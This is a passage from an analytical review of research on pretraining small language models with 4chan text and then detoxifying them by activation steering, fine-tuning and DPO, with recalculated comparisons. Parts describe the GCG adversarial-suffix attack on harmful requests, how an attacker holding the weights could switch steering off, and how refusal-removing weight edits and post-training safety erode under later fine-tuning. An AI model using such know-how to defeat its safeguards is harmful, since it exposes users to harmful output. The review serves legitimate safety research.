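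Toxicity detection, by contrast, improved with every increase in the 4chan share. Li and colleagues showed each model four worked examples and then asked it whether a ToxiGen statement was toxic, yes or no. They counted a statement as toxic if human annotators had rated it above 2.5. The improvement agrees with the small gain in probe accuracy and with the earlier finding in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* that filtering out toxic text makes models worse at recognizing it. But it may partly reflect subject matter, because the minority groups in ToxiGen are also a constant topic on /pol/. Training on /pol/ provides many examples of this kind of hostility, and might improve detection much less for, say, insults between colleagues.

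### What else changes along with toxicity

One difference besides toxicity is that the exposed models trained for longer than the clean one, which could matter at this scale. *Train Once, Answer All* describes 210 billion tokens as seven times the compute-optimal amount for OLMo-2-1B, so the optimum is near 30 billion. A model that stops at 20 billion may still be learning fast enough for any extra text to sharpen its internal concepts.

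There is some reason to expect that a control with extra C4 text would not overturn the main result. The extra text in these runs did not improve scores on the eight benchmarks. And if longer training made a model easier to steer, the 25% model, which trained longest, should have been the least toxic after steering, but the 10% model was.

The equal-token check compares models trained on the same total number of tokens, but only on MMLU. It also doesn't hold the amount of clean text constant. If the common length was 20.1 billion tokens, the 20% model had been trained on only about 16 billion tokens of C4 by then. Li and colleagues could steer those checkpoints and measure their toxicity without training anything new. If the models trained on 4chan text showed an advantage both in that test and against a clean model trained for longer, the quantity of text could not explain it.

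The difference in the kind of text is a more serious problem. C4's rules select for full sentences on pages of some length, with a median of 227 tokens. On /pol/, people answer each other in short posts, often in fragments, with reply numbers and slang. C4's filters would have deleted much of this even if it had been harmless. Li and colleagues don't explain how they turned threads into training text, so it is unclear how much of the forum's layout remained. But the exposed models were certainly trained on far more informal argument between people, and far more text about race and politics, than the clean model was. Any of this might help a model separate toxic from harmless text, for example by giving it many examples of how people talk about the same group.

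The experiment did not include a mixture with text from a non-toxic forum, which would be the simplest way to test whether the benefit comes from the abuse or from the conversational format. If text from a well-moderated forum made the models just as easy to detoxify, the benefit would come from the format. However, a moderated forum would still differ from /pol/ in its topics and slang.

The archive itself offers a closer match, since Papasavva and colleagues attached a Perspective score to every post with text. One could train one model on posts that score above 0.5 and another on the same quantity of low-scoring posts from the same board and years. The 37% of posts that score above 0.5, at some 43 tokens each, come to about 2.1 billion tokens, just about enough for the 10% mixture. The comparison would be imperfect because low-scoring posts on /pol/ include coded hatred that Perspective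 misses, and because picking out single posts breaks up the conversations. If the model trained on high-scoring posts still came out clearly ahead after steering, it would be hard to attribute the difference to anything but toxicity.

Testing a new mixture would take little compute. Each run took less than 12 hours on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, so two seeds would take under 400 chip-hours.

Those controls would explain the effect, but developers usually have to decide how strictly to filter web text, and rarely whether to add a forum like /pol/. For the filtering decision, the most useful extra mixture is the version of C4 that Dodge and colleagues published with every rule applied except the word list. It has 198 billion tokens, including the swearing, sexual content, slurs, medical pages and African American English that the list removed. Training on 20.1 billion tokens of it would show whether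 an ordinary, lightly filtered corpus already contains enough toxic text to give the advantage that Li and colleagues got by adding 4chan text.

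## Toxicity after prompting and activation steering

Li and colleagues tried to suppress toxicity in their models by prompting and by inference-time intervention (ITI). After steering with ITI, the model trained with 10% 4chan text was less toxic than the clean model at every strength they tried. But at the same strength, steering usually increased the 4chan model's prediction error more. When the two models are compared at equal increases in prediction error, the 4chan model has a large advantage on ToxiGen and little or none on RealToxicityPrompts.

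### How inference-time intervention works

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, developed the method to make models more truthful. (Kenneth Li is the first author of both that paper and the 4chan study.) It requires access to the model's activations and a set of labelled texts. Applied to toxicity, it has four steps:

1. Train a linear probe on the output of every attention head, as in the probing experiment on the 1B models.
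2. Rank the heads by probe accuracy and keep the best K.
3. For each of these heads, find a direction θ that points from toxic to non-toxic, and measure the standard deviation σ of the activations along it.
4. While the model writes, add α·σ·θ to the output of each selected head at every new token, where α is the strength of the steering.

The attention step of layer l then becomes

xₗ₊₁ = xₗ + Σₕ Qₕ(Attₕ(Pₕxₗ) + α σₕ θₕ)

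Here xₗ is the residual stream, Pₕ maps it into head h's smaller space, Attₕ brings in information from other tokens, and Qₕ maps the result back. For heads outside the best K, θₕ is zero and the formula reduces to ordinary attention.

Multiplying by σ scales the shift to each head. At a strength of 8, activations with a standard deviation of 0.5 along the direction move by 4 units, and those with a standard deviation of 0.1 move by 0.8. Both shifts are eight standard deviations, far beyond the head's normal variation. *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (2024), which compares several steering methods, warns that ITI and similar methods can overshoot like this. The added vector is also the same whatever the text is about, so steering disturbs the model on harmless text too, which is why the loss on ordinary text rises.

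Li, Patel and colleagues tried two directions for θ, the probe's own direction and the difference between the average activations of the two classes. They tested both on LLaMA-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, using a combined score for truthful and informative answers. With each at its best strength, the probe's direction raised the score from 30.5% to 34.8%, and the difference between averages raised it to 42.3%. A random direction gave 31.2%, so the gain came from the choice of direction and not merely from disturbing the model.

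For toxicity, Li and colleagues always steered 30 heads, at strengths of 4 (weak), 8 (medium) and 12 (strong). They do not specify which kind of direction they used.

### Results at the same strength

Li and colleagues had each model continue 3,000 prompts from ToxiGen and 3,000 from RealToxicityPrompts, then scored the continuations from 0 to 100 with Perspective API. The reported figures are presumably average scores. To check whether detoxification made the models worse at predicting text in general, they measured cross-entropy loss on part of OpenWebText. That corpus contains some abuse, so making insults less likely would itself raise the loss slightly.

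The detoxifying prompt asks for respectful output and tells the model to follow ethical guidelines, promote inclusivity, and avoid stereotypes and misinformation. A base model continues this prompt like any other text, so the prompt works only to the extent that it makes polite continuations more likely.

| Model | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 |
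| Clean, prompted | 32.12 | 31.00 | 2.62 |
| Clean, weak steering | 36.30 | 24.83 | 2.63 |
| Clean, medium steering | 28.31 | 20.41 | 2.72 |
| Clean, strong steering | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan, prompted | 29.07 | 24.84 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan, weak steering | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan, medium steering | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan, strong steering | 2.63 | 7.11 | 3.23 |

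The two prompted models have the same loss, so their scores are comparable. The exposed model is less toxic by 3 points on ToxiGen and 6 on RealToxicityPrompts. On RealToxicityPrompts, the instruction barely changed the clean model's toxicity but nearly halved the exposed model's.

With the prompt, the exposed model's toxicity fell to 25, below the clean model's level of 31. Part of the drop may occur because the exposed model has learned two very different kinds of text, and a formal sentence about ethical guidelines is strong evidence that what follows is not a 4chan thread. But that alone would probably return its toxicity only to about 31, so the exposed model seems to have gained something beyond the ability to tell forum posts from web pages. Li and colleagues report only one wording of the prompt, so some of the gap could be specific to that wording.

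Weak steering gives the most striking contrast between the models, though it raised the loss of both by 0.03. It reduced the clean model's toxicity by 5 points on ToxiGen and 6 on RealToxicityPrompts, and the exposed model's by 33 and 26.

At higher strengths, steering raised the exposed model's loss more than the clean model's. Medium steering raised the loss by 0.23 for the exposed model and 0.12 for the clean model, while strong steering raised it by 0.61 and 0.28. A rise of 0.61 means the model gives the correct token about 46% less probability on average, compared with 24% less for a rise of 0.28.

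This fits poorly with the theory that toxic text makes the toxicity direction less entangled, because less entanglement should mean fewer side effects from each unit of steering. However, the same strength may not move activations equally far in each model. The formula multiplies α by each model's own σ, and the activations of a model trained on billions of tokens from 4chan may well vary more along the toxicity direction. In *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, the best strength for ITI was 8 on one model and 3 on another. Li and colleagues could resolve this by reporting how far the activations moved in each model.

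### The low point near 10%

Li and colleagues also steered the models trained on the other mixtures and measured their toxicity on ToxiGen. Without steering, toxicity rose as the 4chan share increased from 0% to 20%. With steering, it fell until the share reached 10% and then rose, but stayed below the clean model's level. They call this curve "smile-shaped" and treat 10% as the best share for models of this size and amount of data, but advise developers to find their own by experiment.

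The curve compares mixtures at the same steering strength, and Li and colleagues give steered losses only for the 0% and 10% models. If the increase in loss from steering keeps growing with the 4chan share, the best mixture at a fixed loss could have less 4chan text, perhaps 5%.

They also picked the 10% model for the main comparison because it had the lowest steered toxicity on ToxiGen, then reported its ToxiGen scores as the result. Choosing the best of five exposed models on the same evaluation tends to overstate how well that model does, since the best score is usually partly due to luck. Luck is unlikely to explain a gap of about 20 points, especially as the other exposed models also beat the clean one. The RealToxicityPrompts scores weren't used to choose the model, so they should be less affected by this bias.

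### The comparison at equal loss

The steered models in the table never have exactly the same loss, but two settings of the exposed model, at 2.65 and 2.85, fall within the clean model's range. Drawing straight lines between the clean model's settings gives an estimate of its toxicity at those two losses. For example, 2.65 lies two ninths of the way from 2.63 to 2.72, so the clean model's ToxiGen score there would be

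36.30 − (2/9)(36.30 − 28.31) ≈ 34.5

Li and colleagues do not make this comparison. The clean scores and the leads below are new calculations from their figures.

| Loss | Prompts | Clean (interpolated) | 10% 4chan | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.65 | ToxiGen | 34.5 | 16.3 | 18.3 |
| 2.65 | RealToxicityPrompts | 23.8 | 20.1 | 3.8 |
| 2.85 | ToxiGen | 21.4 | 8.2 | 13.2 |
| 2.85 | RealToxicityPrompts | 14.7 | 14.3 | 0.4 |

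The advantage on ToxiGen holds even without the interpolation, because the exposed model under weak steering is less toxic than the clean model under strong steering (16.25 against 19.82) and predicts text better (2.65 against 2.88).

On RealToxicityPrompts, neither model has a clear advantage at a loss of 2.85. The clean model's toxicity falls more slowly as its loss rises, so a straight line between two settings slightly overstates its toxicity. If the true curve bends the same way throughout, the clean model's score at 2.85 is between 14.0 and 14.7, a range that includes the exposed model's score of 14.28.

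The lead of about 4 points at a loss of 2.65 is more credible and matters more in practice, because few developers would accept a loss of 2.85 from a model that could have 2.60. But it depends on a single loss figure, the exposed model's under weak steering, which looks slightly low. In the clean model, the rise in loss grows roughly with the square of the steering strength (0.03, 0.12 and 0.28). If the exposed model followed the same pattern, its rise under weak steering would be about 0.06, judging by its rises of 0.23 and 0.61 at higher strengths. The reported rise is 0.03. Perhaps steering the exposed model slightly away from 4chan's style also makes it better at predicting web text, which offsets part of the rise. If the loss had been 2.68 instead, the leads would shrink to about 16 points on ToxiGen and 2 on RealToxicityPrompts.

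The exposed model's lowest scores, 2.63 and 7.11, can't be compared with clean-model scores at the same loss, because Li and colleagues did not steer the clean model hard enough for its loss to reach 3.23. Extending the clean model's last line segment to that loss doesn't help, because it gives about 1 on ToxiGen but an impossible score below zero on RealToxicityPrompts. Li and colleagues present the exposed model's low scores as a new record achieved without harm to downstream performance, but the benchmark results they report are for the models before steering. Some of the fall in toxicity at this loss may come from worse text. Steering along random directions until the loss reached 3.23 would show how much of it does.

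They also write that the exposed model under weak steering outperforms all the baselines in detoxification while keeping the lowest loss. That holds against the fine-tuned models and the tagging methods described below, which all have losses of at least 2.68, but not against every row of the table. The clean model has a lower loss with prompting (2.62) or weak steering (2.63), and under strong steering it has a lower RealToxicityPrompts score than the weakly steered exposed model (13.33 against 20.09).

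*Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* offers a rough check from other models. Its tests allowed perplexity, the exponential of the loss, to rise by less than 1 on Wikipedia sentences. Within that limit, ITI cut the share of toxic continuations from 4.17% to 0.74% in Gemma2-2B and from 5.80% to 1.60% in Llama3-8B, while the loss rose by only about 0.06 and 0.05 respectively. For a loss increase of 0.05, the toxicity score of Li and colleagues' clean model falls from 41 to about 35 on ToxiGen and from 31 to about 24 on RealToxicityPrompts.

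The comparison is rough, because Gemma and Llama are larger models and the share of continuations above a threshold can fall much faster than an average score. Still, it is a reason to suspect that a small model trained only on C4, which has almost no swearing, is unusually hard to steer. If so, adding 4chan text may partly fix a weakness that models trained on ordinary web text don't have.

### Tagging toxic text during pretraining

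Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023), in *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, kept toxic text in the corpus and labelled it. MEDA puts a toxicity score before a passage, and INST puts a sentence there, such as one stating that the post is non-toxic. To get non-toxic output, the developer puts the non-toxic label before the prompt. In models with 357 million and 1.3 billion parameters, INST cut the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts by 61%, compared with 17% for replacing toxic passages with harmless ones. Li and colleagues trained their own versions of both methods. MEDA scored 22.02 on ToxiGen and 28.32 on RealToxicityPrompts at a loss of 2.71, and INST scored 18.99 and 30.09 at 2.73. At those losses, interpolating between weak and medium steering puts the 10% model at about 13 or 14 on ToxiGen and 18 on RealToxicityPrompts, lower than both baselines. But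 the MEDA baseline may be weaker than it should be, because Li and colleagues describe it as using the actual Perspective score, whereas Prabhumoye and colleagues used just two values, 0.1 and 0.5. When Prabhumoye and colleagues tried raw scores in a small model, the reduction in the chance of toxic output shrank from 36% to 7%.

### Did ToxiGen supply the steering directions?

Li and colleagues used ToxiGen texts for their probing experiment, but they don't state which texts they used to find the steering directions. If they used ToxiGen for this too, the directions came from the same kind of text as one of the two benchmarks, while RealToxicityPrompts was unfamiliar. This could help explain why the exposed model's advantage under steering is so much larger on ToxiGen. The prompting results fit this explanation, because prompting uses no directions and the exposed model's advantage under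 prompting is larger on RealToxicityPrompts.

It can't be the whole explanation, though. Before steering, the exposed model is 8 points worse than the clean one on ToxiGen and 15 points worse on RealToxicityPrompts. Weak steering lowers the exposed model's toxicity by 28 points more than the clean model's on ToxiGen, and by 20 points more on RealToxicityPrompts. Nearly half of the difference between the benchmarks therefore comes from the exposed model's worse starting point on RealToxicityPrompts, which is unrelated to the steering directions. Some of the rest may come from the subject matter that ToxiGen shares with the 4chan board.

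Results from other experiments differ on how much the source of a direction matters. *Genesis Steering* (Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues, 2026) built a direction from each of seven datasets to control whether a model refuses a request, using the same method and 256 examples each time. In Tülu-3-8B, an open model, the best direction could change the response to 99% of prompts on average, and the worst could change 73%. This is a large effect, but the experiment tested refusal rather than toxicity.

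Li, Patel and colleagues, on the other hand, found that directions from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, also helped on three other question sets. Accuracy at picking the right answer rose by 4.7, 1.5 and 4.5 points on those sets, compared with 3.1 points on TruthfulQA itself. The directions therefore seem to have transferred well, although the researchers describe the gains on the other sets as smaller than on TruthfulQA.

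The test prompts may overlap with the texts used to find the directions, but this is a lesser worry. Li, Patel and colleagues kept test questions out of the data they used to find directions, while the toxicity study mentions no such split. If all 3,000 ToxiGen prompts came from the 8,960 probe texts, about 2,400 of them would also have trained the probes. But a probe could not memorise many of its roughly 7,200 training texts, because it has only 64 or 128 weights, depending on which description of the architecture is correct.

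A better test would derive the steering directions from the Jigsaw comments that Li and colleagues had already used for their word lists, then steer both models again. If the exposed model still led by about 18 points on ToxiGen at a loss of 2.65, the source of the directions would not explain the advantage.

The scoring may also overstate the benefit of steering, particularly on ToxiGen. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective systematically misses implicit hate, and that early versions gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences that named an identity, such as "I am a gay man". A steered model could therefore score lower on ToxiGen prompts if it stopped naming the minority group or expressed hostility more politely. People would have to read a sample of the continuations to tell these cases from a real improvement.

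Rescoring the old continuations would not help much, even while Perspective is still available. Jigsaw has retrained the classifier without announcing every change. Hartmann and colleagues describe one case in which rescoring RealToxicityPrompts with a later version cut the number of prompts labelled toxic by 49%. The study's scores are therefore a poor guide to how its models compare with models other researchers scored at other times.

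## Toxicity after fine-tuning, and resistance to adversarial prompts

Steering doesn't change a model's weights, but most developers also use supervised fine-tuning, and often preference training, which do. Li and colleagues tried both on their models. After supervised fine-tuning, the models trained on 4chan text were slightly less toxic than the clean one. After DPO, a preference training method, they were much less toxic. In a separate test, the steered 4chan model resisted adversarial prompts slightly better than the steered clean model, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

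### Results by 4chan share

| 4chan share | Fine-tuned: ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss | DPO: ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.27 | 28.00 | 2.68 | 38.86 | 29.67 | 2.71 |
| 5% | 38.40 | 26.21 | 2.69 | 33.91 | 19.85 | 2.70 |
| 10% | 37.62 | 25.78 | 2.71 | 27.45 | 13.02 | 2.73 |
| 15% | 37.45 | 25.81 | 2.73 | 26.88 | 13.19 | 2.74 |
| 20% | 38.20 | 26.39 | 2.75 | 29.34 | 15.97 | 2.75 |

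Before supervised fine-tuning, the 10% model was more toxic than the clean model by 8 points on ToxiGen and 15 on RealToxicityPrompts. Afterwards it was less toxic by about 2 points on each, but its loss was also 0.03 higher. In the steering experiment, steering that raised the clean base model's loss by 0.03 cut its toxicity by 5 or 6 points. If light steering works about as well on a fine-tuned model, the clean model would be less toxic than the 10% model at equal loss.

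After DPO, the 10% model beat the clean model by 11 points on ToxiGen and 17 on RealToxicityPrompts, though its loss was 0.02 higher. The 5% model is the clearest evidence for including toxic data, because it beat the clean model by 5 and 10 points with a slightly lower loss.

The DPO results also make it less likely that the advantage of 4chan text depends on steering directions found in ToxiGen texts. DPO uses no such directions, and the advantage with DPO is larger on RealToxicityPrompts. At the same loss, DPO leaves the 10% model more toxic than steering would on ToxiGen, but less toxic on RealToxicityPrompts. So the benefit appears on both benchmarks, but its size depends heavily on the method.

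Li and colleagues see the same smile-shaped curve after fine-tuning as under steering. The dip is clear for DPO, but after supervised fine-tuning all five ToxiGen scores lie within 2 points of each other. They give no error bars, and retraining the models might change the scores by that much. The best share of toxic data is also uncertain, because the 10% and 15% models differ by less than 0.6 points on every measure.

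### Training data that did not target toxicity

Li and colleagues took their datasets from a recipe that the chipmaker AMD (2024) published for its own 1B models. AMD fine-tuned first on Tulu V2, a general instruction dataset of 0.66 billion tokens, and then on about 7 billion tokens from OpenHermes 2.5, WebInstructSub and Code-Feedback, which add science, mathematics and programming. It then applied DPO using the UltraFeedback dataset.

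AMD had pretrained on 1.3 trillion tokens, so this fine-tuning added about 0.6% more text. Li and colleagues don't report how much of the data they used. If they used all of it, they added more than a third to the clean model's 20.1 billion tokens. That would be more like a second round of pretraining on polite text than a light adjustment, and it could explain why the 10% model was no longer at a disadvantage.

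For *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) collected 63,967 instructions and had four models from a pool of 17 answer each one. GPT-4 then scored the answers for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Cui and colleagues did not deliberately include conversations about safety, and they warn that models trained on the data may still be toxic when prompted adversarially.

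That makes the DPO results rather strange. If Li and colleagues followed AMD's order, the DPO stage alone lowered the clean model's ToxiGen score by 0.4 points and raised its RealToxicityPrompts score by 1.7. In the 10% model, the same stage lowered the two scores by 10 and 13 points. Some of the worse answers in UltraFeedback may be ruder than the better ones, and a model that represents toxicity clearly may learn more from that difference. Removing every pair in which the worse answer is also the more toxic one, then repeating DPO, would test this. If the 10% model still improved far more than the clean model, something else would have to explain the gap.

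The choice of data also makes the clean model a weak baseline. A developer who wanted less toxic output would probably train on pairs that differ in toxicity, and DPO might then improve the clean model by much more than the 2.5 points it gained here.

### How DPO suppresses toxicity

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) used pairs of that kind to train GPT-2 medium, which has the same number of layers and width as the design Li and colleagues describe for their own models. They made 24,576 pairs by having the model continue Wikipedia sentences once normally and once with a push towards toxicity. Training converged after about 6,000 pairs. On 1,199 RealToxicityPrompts chosen to provoke extremely toxic text, average toxicity on the Perspective scale fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

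GPT-2's web training corpus contained far more abuse than C4, so a model trained only on C4 might respond less to DPO. But Lee and colleagues released their preference pairs, and a short DPO run with them on the clean and 10% models would show whether the lead persists when the fine-tuning data targets toxicity.

For each pair, DPO minimises

L = −log σ( β log [π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log [π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)] )

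Here x is the prompt, y⁺ is the better answer and y⁻ is the worse one. π is the probability under the model being trained, π₀ is the probability under a frozen copy of the starting model, β is a constant, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't use y⁻, so the model gets no examples of what to avoid.

Lee and colleagues looked for the effect of DPO in the model's MLP layers, which alternate with its attention layers. Each neuron i in such a layer has a key vector kᵢ and a value vector vᵢ, and the layer adds

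Σ f(kᵢ · x) vᵢ

to the residual stream, where x now stands for the incoming activations and f is a fixed nonlinear function. The key controls when the neuron fires, and the value determines which words it then makes more likely. Some neurons had values that promoted swear words or insults.

DPO barely changed the toxic neurons. Every set of weights kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version. Small changes spread over earlier layers had shifted the activations away from the toxic neurons' keys, so the neurons fired less. To confirm that the model could still produce toxic text, Lee and colleagues multiplied the keys of seven toxic neurons by ten. Toxicity went back up to 0.458, and the model predicted ordinary text as well as before.

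Damping a few toxic neurons explains only part of how DPO reduces toxicity. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) examined GPT-2 medium and three larger models. They gave the 256 most toxic neurons in each original model the activations they had after DPO, and left the other neurons unchanged. This reproduced 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 and as little as 2.5% in the others. The rest of the effect came from tiny shifts across all the neurons, with about half moving towards less toxicity and half towards more. Yang and colleagues then changed the activations of 55% of neurons by 1% without any training, each in the direction that reduced toxicity. This matched or beat DPO in all four models, though with somewhat worse results on a test of text quality.

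DPO on toxicity pairs works much like steering, since both shift activations along a toxicity direction. This would explain why 4chan text helped a lot with both methods but little with supervised fine-tuning. Lee and colleagues conjecture that DPO makes small changes across the model because it penalises departures from the starting model, whereas supervised fine-tuning, which has no such penalty, can make large changes in a few places. Supervised fine-tuning may therefore benefit less from a clear toxicity direction.

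However, Li and colleagues used different data for the two methods, so the data could be the reason rather than the methods themselves. Supervised fine-tuning on only the better answers from UltraFeedback would help separate the two explanations.

### What happens if the suppression fails

If DPO leaves toxic abilities in place, the 10% model retains more of them than the clean one. Any failure of its detoxification would then be more harmful, because a model that loses its detoxification presumably goes back to writing like its base model.

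A rough calculation shows when that cost outweighs the benefit. Let p be the chance that detoxification fails completely, and assume it is the same for both models. Let A be the exposed model's advantage when detoxification works and H its handicap when it fails. The exposed model is less toxic on average if

(1 − p)A > pH, or p < A/(A + H)

For the 10% model after DPO, A is 11.4 on ToxiGen and 16.7 on RealToxicityPrompts, and H is 8.1 and 14.9. The exposed model is then the better choice unless detoxification fails more than about half the time (58% and 53%). After supervised fine-tuning, these thresholds are only 17% and 13%. The calculation treats all toxic output as equally bad, which makes the exposed model look better than it should if its worst output is much worse than anything the clean model can produce. The assumption of equal failure rates also needs testing, and the adversarial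 experiment is the only evidence on it from these models.

### The GCG attack

GCG is an automated attack that searches for text to add to the end of a harmful request to make a model more likely to comply. Li and colleagues tested it on 200 requests from AdvBench, a standard list of harmful instructions. Without steering, the attack succeeded on 80% of the requests for the clean model and 82% for the 10% model. With strong steering, it succeeded on 46% for the clean model and 38.5% for the 10% model. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that toxic pretraining can make a model more resistant to attack.

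Steering accounts for most of the improvement. It lowered the clean model's rate by 34 points, and 4chan text lowered the steered rate by a further 7.5. In counts, the attack succeeded 92 times against the steered clean model and 77 times against the steered 10% model. Treating the two sets of results as independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.46 × 0.54/200 + 0.385 × 0.615/200) ≈ 0.049

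This gives a 95% interval of 7.5 ± 9.7 points, or roughly −2 to 17, so the true difference could be zero.

If both models received the same 200 requests, comparing them request by request could narrow the interval. The interval would exclude zero if the two models' outcomes differed on fewer than about 60 requests, but Li and colleagues report only the totals. Neither calculation accounts for variation between training runs, which could easily shift a success rate by several points.

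Strong steering also raised the 10% model's loss much more than the clean model's, and a model that writes worse text may be worse at producing harmful answers too. A fairer comparison would have used medium steering on the 10% model, which brings its loss close to that of the strongly steered clean model.

Li and colleagues do not explain what counts as a successful attack, and the effect of damaged text on the result depends on that definition. Some researchers count any answer without a refusal phrase, which would include gibberish, while others count only answers that a classifier judges harmful, which would exclude it. The models in this test were base models with no refusal training, so a count of refusals would mean little. It would also help to know how often they complied without an attack.

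The test also measures compliance with harmful requests, not toxicity. A model can give polite instructions for a crime, or insult someone without helping anyone do harm. Steering against toxic language may have reduced compliance because the concepts of toxicity and harm overlap inside the model, or because any strong disturbance interferes with the attack. A control with random steering directions would also help distinguish these explanations.

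Li and colleagues don't describe an attack designed to get around steering. They also don't say whether steering was on when they used GCG to search for adversarial strings. If it was off, the lower success rates show only that strings found for the unsteered model transfer poorly to the steered one. GCG also requires access to the model's internals, and an attacker who has the weights could turn steering off. The success rates would then be 80% and 82%, with no benefit from 4chan text. Fine-tuning and DPO are harder to undo because they change the weights, but Li and colleagues did not attack models detoxified with either method.

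### Whether later training could restore toxicity

Detoxification can also fail without an attacker, because people often fine-tune a model again for their own purposes. Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, found that a small amount of fine-tuning on non-adversarial data could significantly change the toxicity of Gemma, Llama and Phi models that their developers had already tuned. Toxicity also varied in hard-to-predict ways among versions fine-tuned by community members.

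The 10% model may be more fragile. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) reports that post-trained models return quickly to their pretraining distribution when later training opposes the post-training. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) draws on that work and describes a "rebound" effect, in which more deeply aligned models revert faster because they have moved further from their starting point. DPO moved the 10% model by 22 points on ToxiGen and 33 on RealToxicityPrompts, and the clean model by less than 3 on either. If distance has this effect, the 10% model would revert faster, and to a higher level of toxicity. However, the rebound experiments used training data that directly opposed the alignment, which is a harsher test than, say, fine-tuning on mathematics.

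The best evidence on whether steering survives further training comes from Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* They built steering permanently into the weights of five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. For a direction d of length 1, they replaced each weight matrix W that writes to the residual stream with

W′ = W − a·d(dᵀW)

where a sets how much of the direction to remove. Using the direction for refusal, they cut the average share of harmful requests that the models refused from 90% to 6%. They then trained the models further on general data, in which about one example in a thousand was a refusal. After supervised fine-tuning, the refusal rate was back up to 61%. After reinforcement learning, in which a separate model scores the answers, it was only 7%. The two runs used different data and settings, so the gap doesn't show that one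 method is gentler than the other.

Training reversed no more than 0.8% of the change to the weights in any run, so the models had recovered their refusals by some other route. Checking that a steering edit is intact therefore doesn't show that it still works. Toxic writing might return in the same way after detoxification, since the model could also produce it before the edit. A little rude text in later training data might be enough. Another edit, which made answers shorter, mostly survived supervised fine-tuning in three of the five models, and Glass and colleagues point out that the training data contained little that worked against it.

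Where possible, Glass and colleagues recommend steering during generation instead, as Li and colleagues do, because the developer can find the direction again after each round of training. This may matter because directions can move during training. In *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) tracked the refusal direction in three models during instruction fine-tuning and found that it drifted throughout, most sharply in the first pass over the data. When they penalised changes in the activations along the original direction, the models stayed safer.

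But the original model's refusal direction can work better than one found after fine-tuning. In *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied Llama-2-7b-chat after medical fine-tuning, when GCG attacks succeeded 31% of the time. Strengthening the original model's refusal direction in the weights of one layer cut this to 4%, while using the direction found in the fine-tuned model at the same layer cut it only to 25%. So a developer should test both directions. All of these results are about refusal, and a toxicity direction may behave differently.

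Li and colleagues could test durability directly on their existing models by fine-tuning the clean and 10% models further on harmless data after DPO and measuring toxicity at intervals. Other researchers have tested safety-trained 1.7B models in a similar way. The 10% model would lose its advantage on ToxiGen only if its score rose by 11 points more than the clean model's.

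## Experiments that filter web text by toxicity score

Between 2021 and 2023, four research groups trained language models on large corpora with and without their most toxic documents. The toxic text was whatever the corpus already contained, so these experiments are closer to what developers do than the 4chan mixture. In all four, filtering made the models write less toxic text. Only one group, at DeepMind, then detoxified both the filtered and the unfiltered models, and the filtered ones nearly always ended up less toxic. The DeepMind experiment did not reproduce the advantage that Li and colleagues found for models exposed to toxic text, but it was a weak test of their explanation.

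The models have between 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards, and none of them received the safety training that chatbots now get. Later researchers applied safety training to models with 1.7 billion parameters that had been pretrained on filtered or unfiltered text.

### Toxic output and toxicity detection

*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* compares models with 1.5 billion parameters trained on filtered versions of C4 and the Pile. The Pile combines 22 sources, including books, scientific papers, code and web pages. The researchers used the version of C4 without the "bad words" filter, and tested that filter separately. They scored every document with Perspective API and removed those above a threshold. For one more model, they removed the least toxic text instead.

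In the table, toxic output is the percentage of harmless RealToxicityPrompts for which at least one of 25 continuations scored 0.5 or more. Detection is the average score on four tests, including ToxiGen, on which the researchers first fine-tuned each model. A model that guesses gets 50, and a perfect one gets 100.

| Text removed | C4: kept | C4: toxic output | C4: detection | Pile: kept | Pile: toxic output | Pile: detection |
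|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least toxic | 92% | 49.6 | 90.1 | – | – | – |
| None | 100% | 41.8 | 88.9 | 100% | 44.4 | 88.6 |
| Above 0.95 | 98% | 41.9 | 88.3 | 99% | 43.9 | 88.2 |
| Above 0.9 | 95% | 40.3 | 88.1 | 97% | 41.9 | 87.8 |
| Above 0.7 | 86% | 34.8 | 87.5 | 91% | 39.9 | 87.7 |
| Above 0.5 | 76% | 30.0 | 87.3 | 81% | 35.0 | 87.2 |
| Above 0.3 | 61% | 19.8 | 84.3 | 60% | 31.4 | 86.2 |
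| Word list | 79% | 31.8 | 87.3 | 71% | 33.6 | 87.2 |

Filtering reduced toxic output much more than it reduced the models' ability to detect toxicity. Removing all text with a toxicity score above 0.5 from C4 cut toxic output by more than a quarter and detection by less than 2 points. On toxic prompts, the strictest filter lowered the chance of a toxic continuation from 85% to 55% for models trained on C4, but only from 89% to 79% for models trained on the Pile.

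Most of the drop in detection came from DynaHate, a dataset people wrote to mislead classifiers. The strictest C4 filter lowered the score on its hardest round from 84.2 to 75.6, but on ToxiGen only from 91.1 to 90.2. Fine-tuning shows a model many labelled examples, which may make up for most of what it missed in pretraining. Li and colleagues gave their models only four examples, so their test depended more on what the models had already learned.

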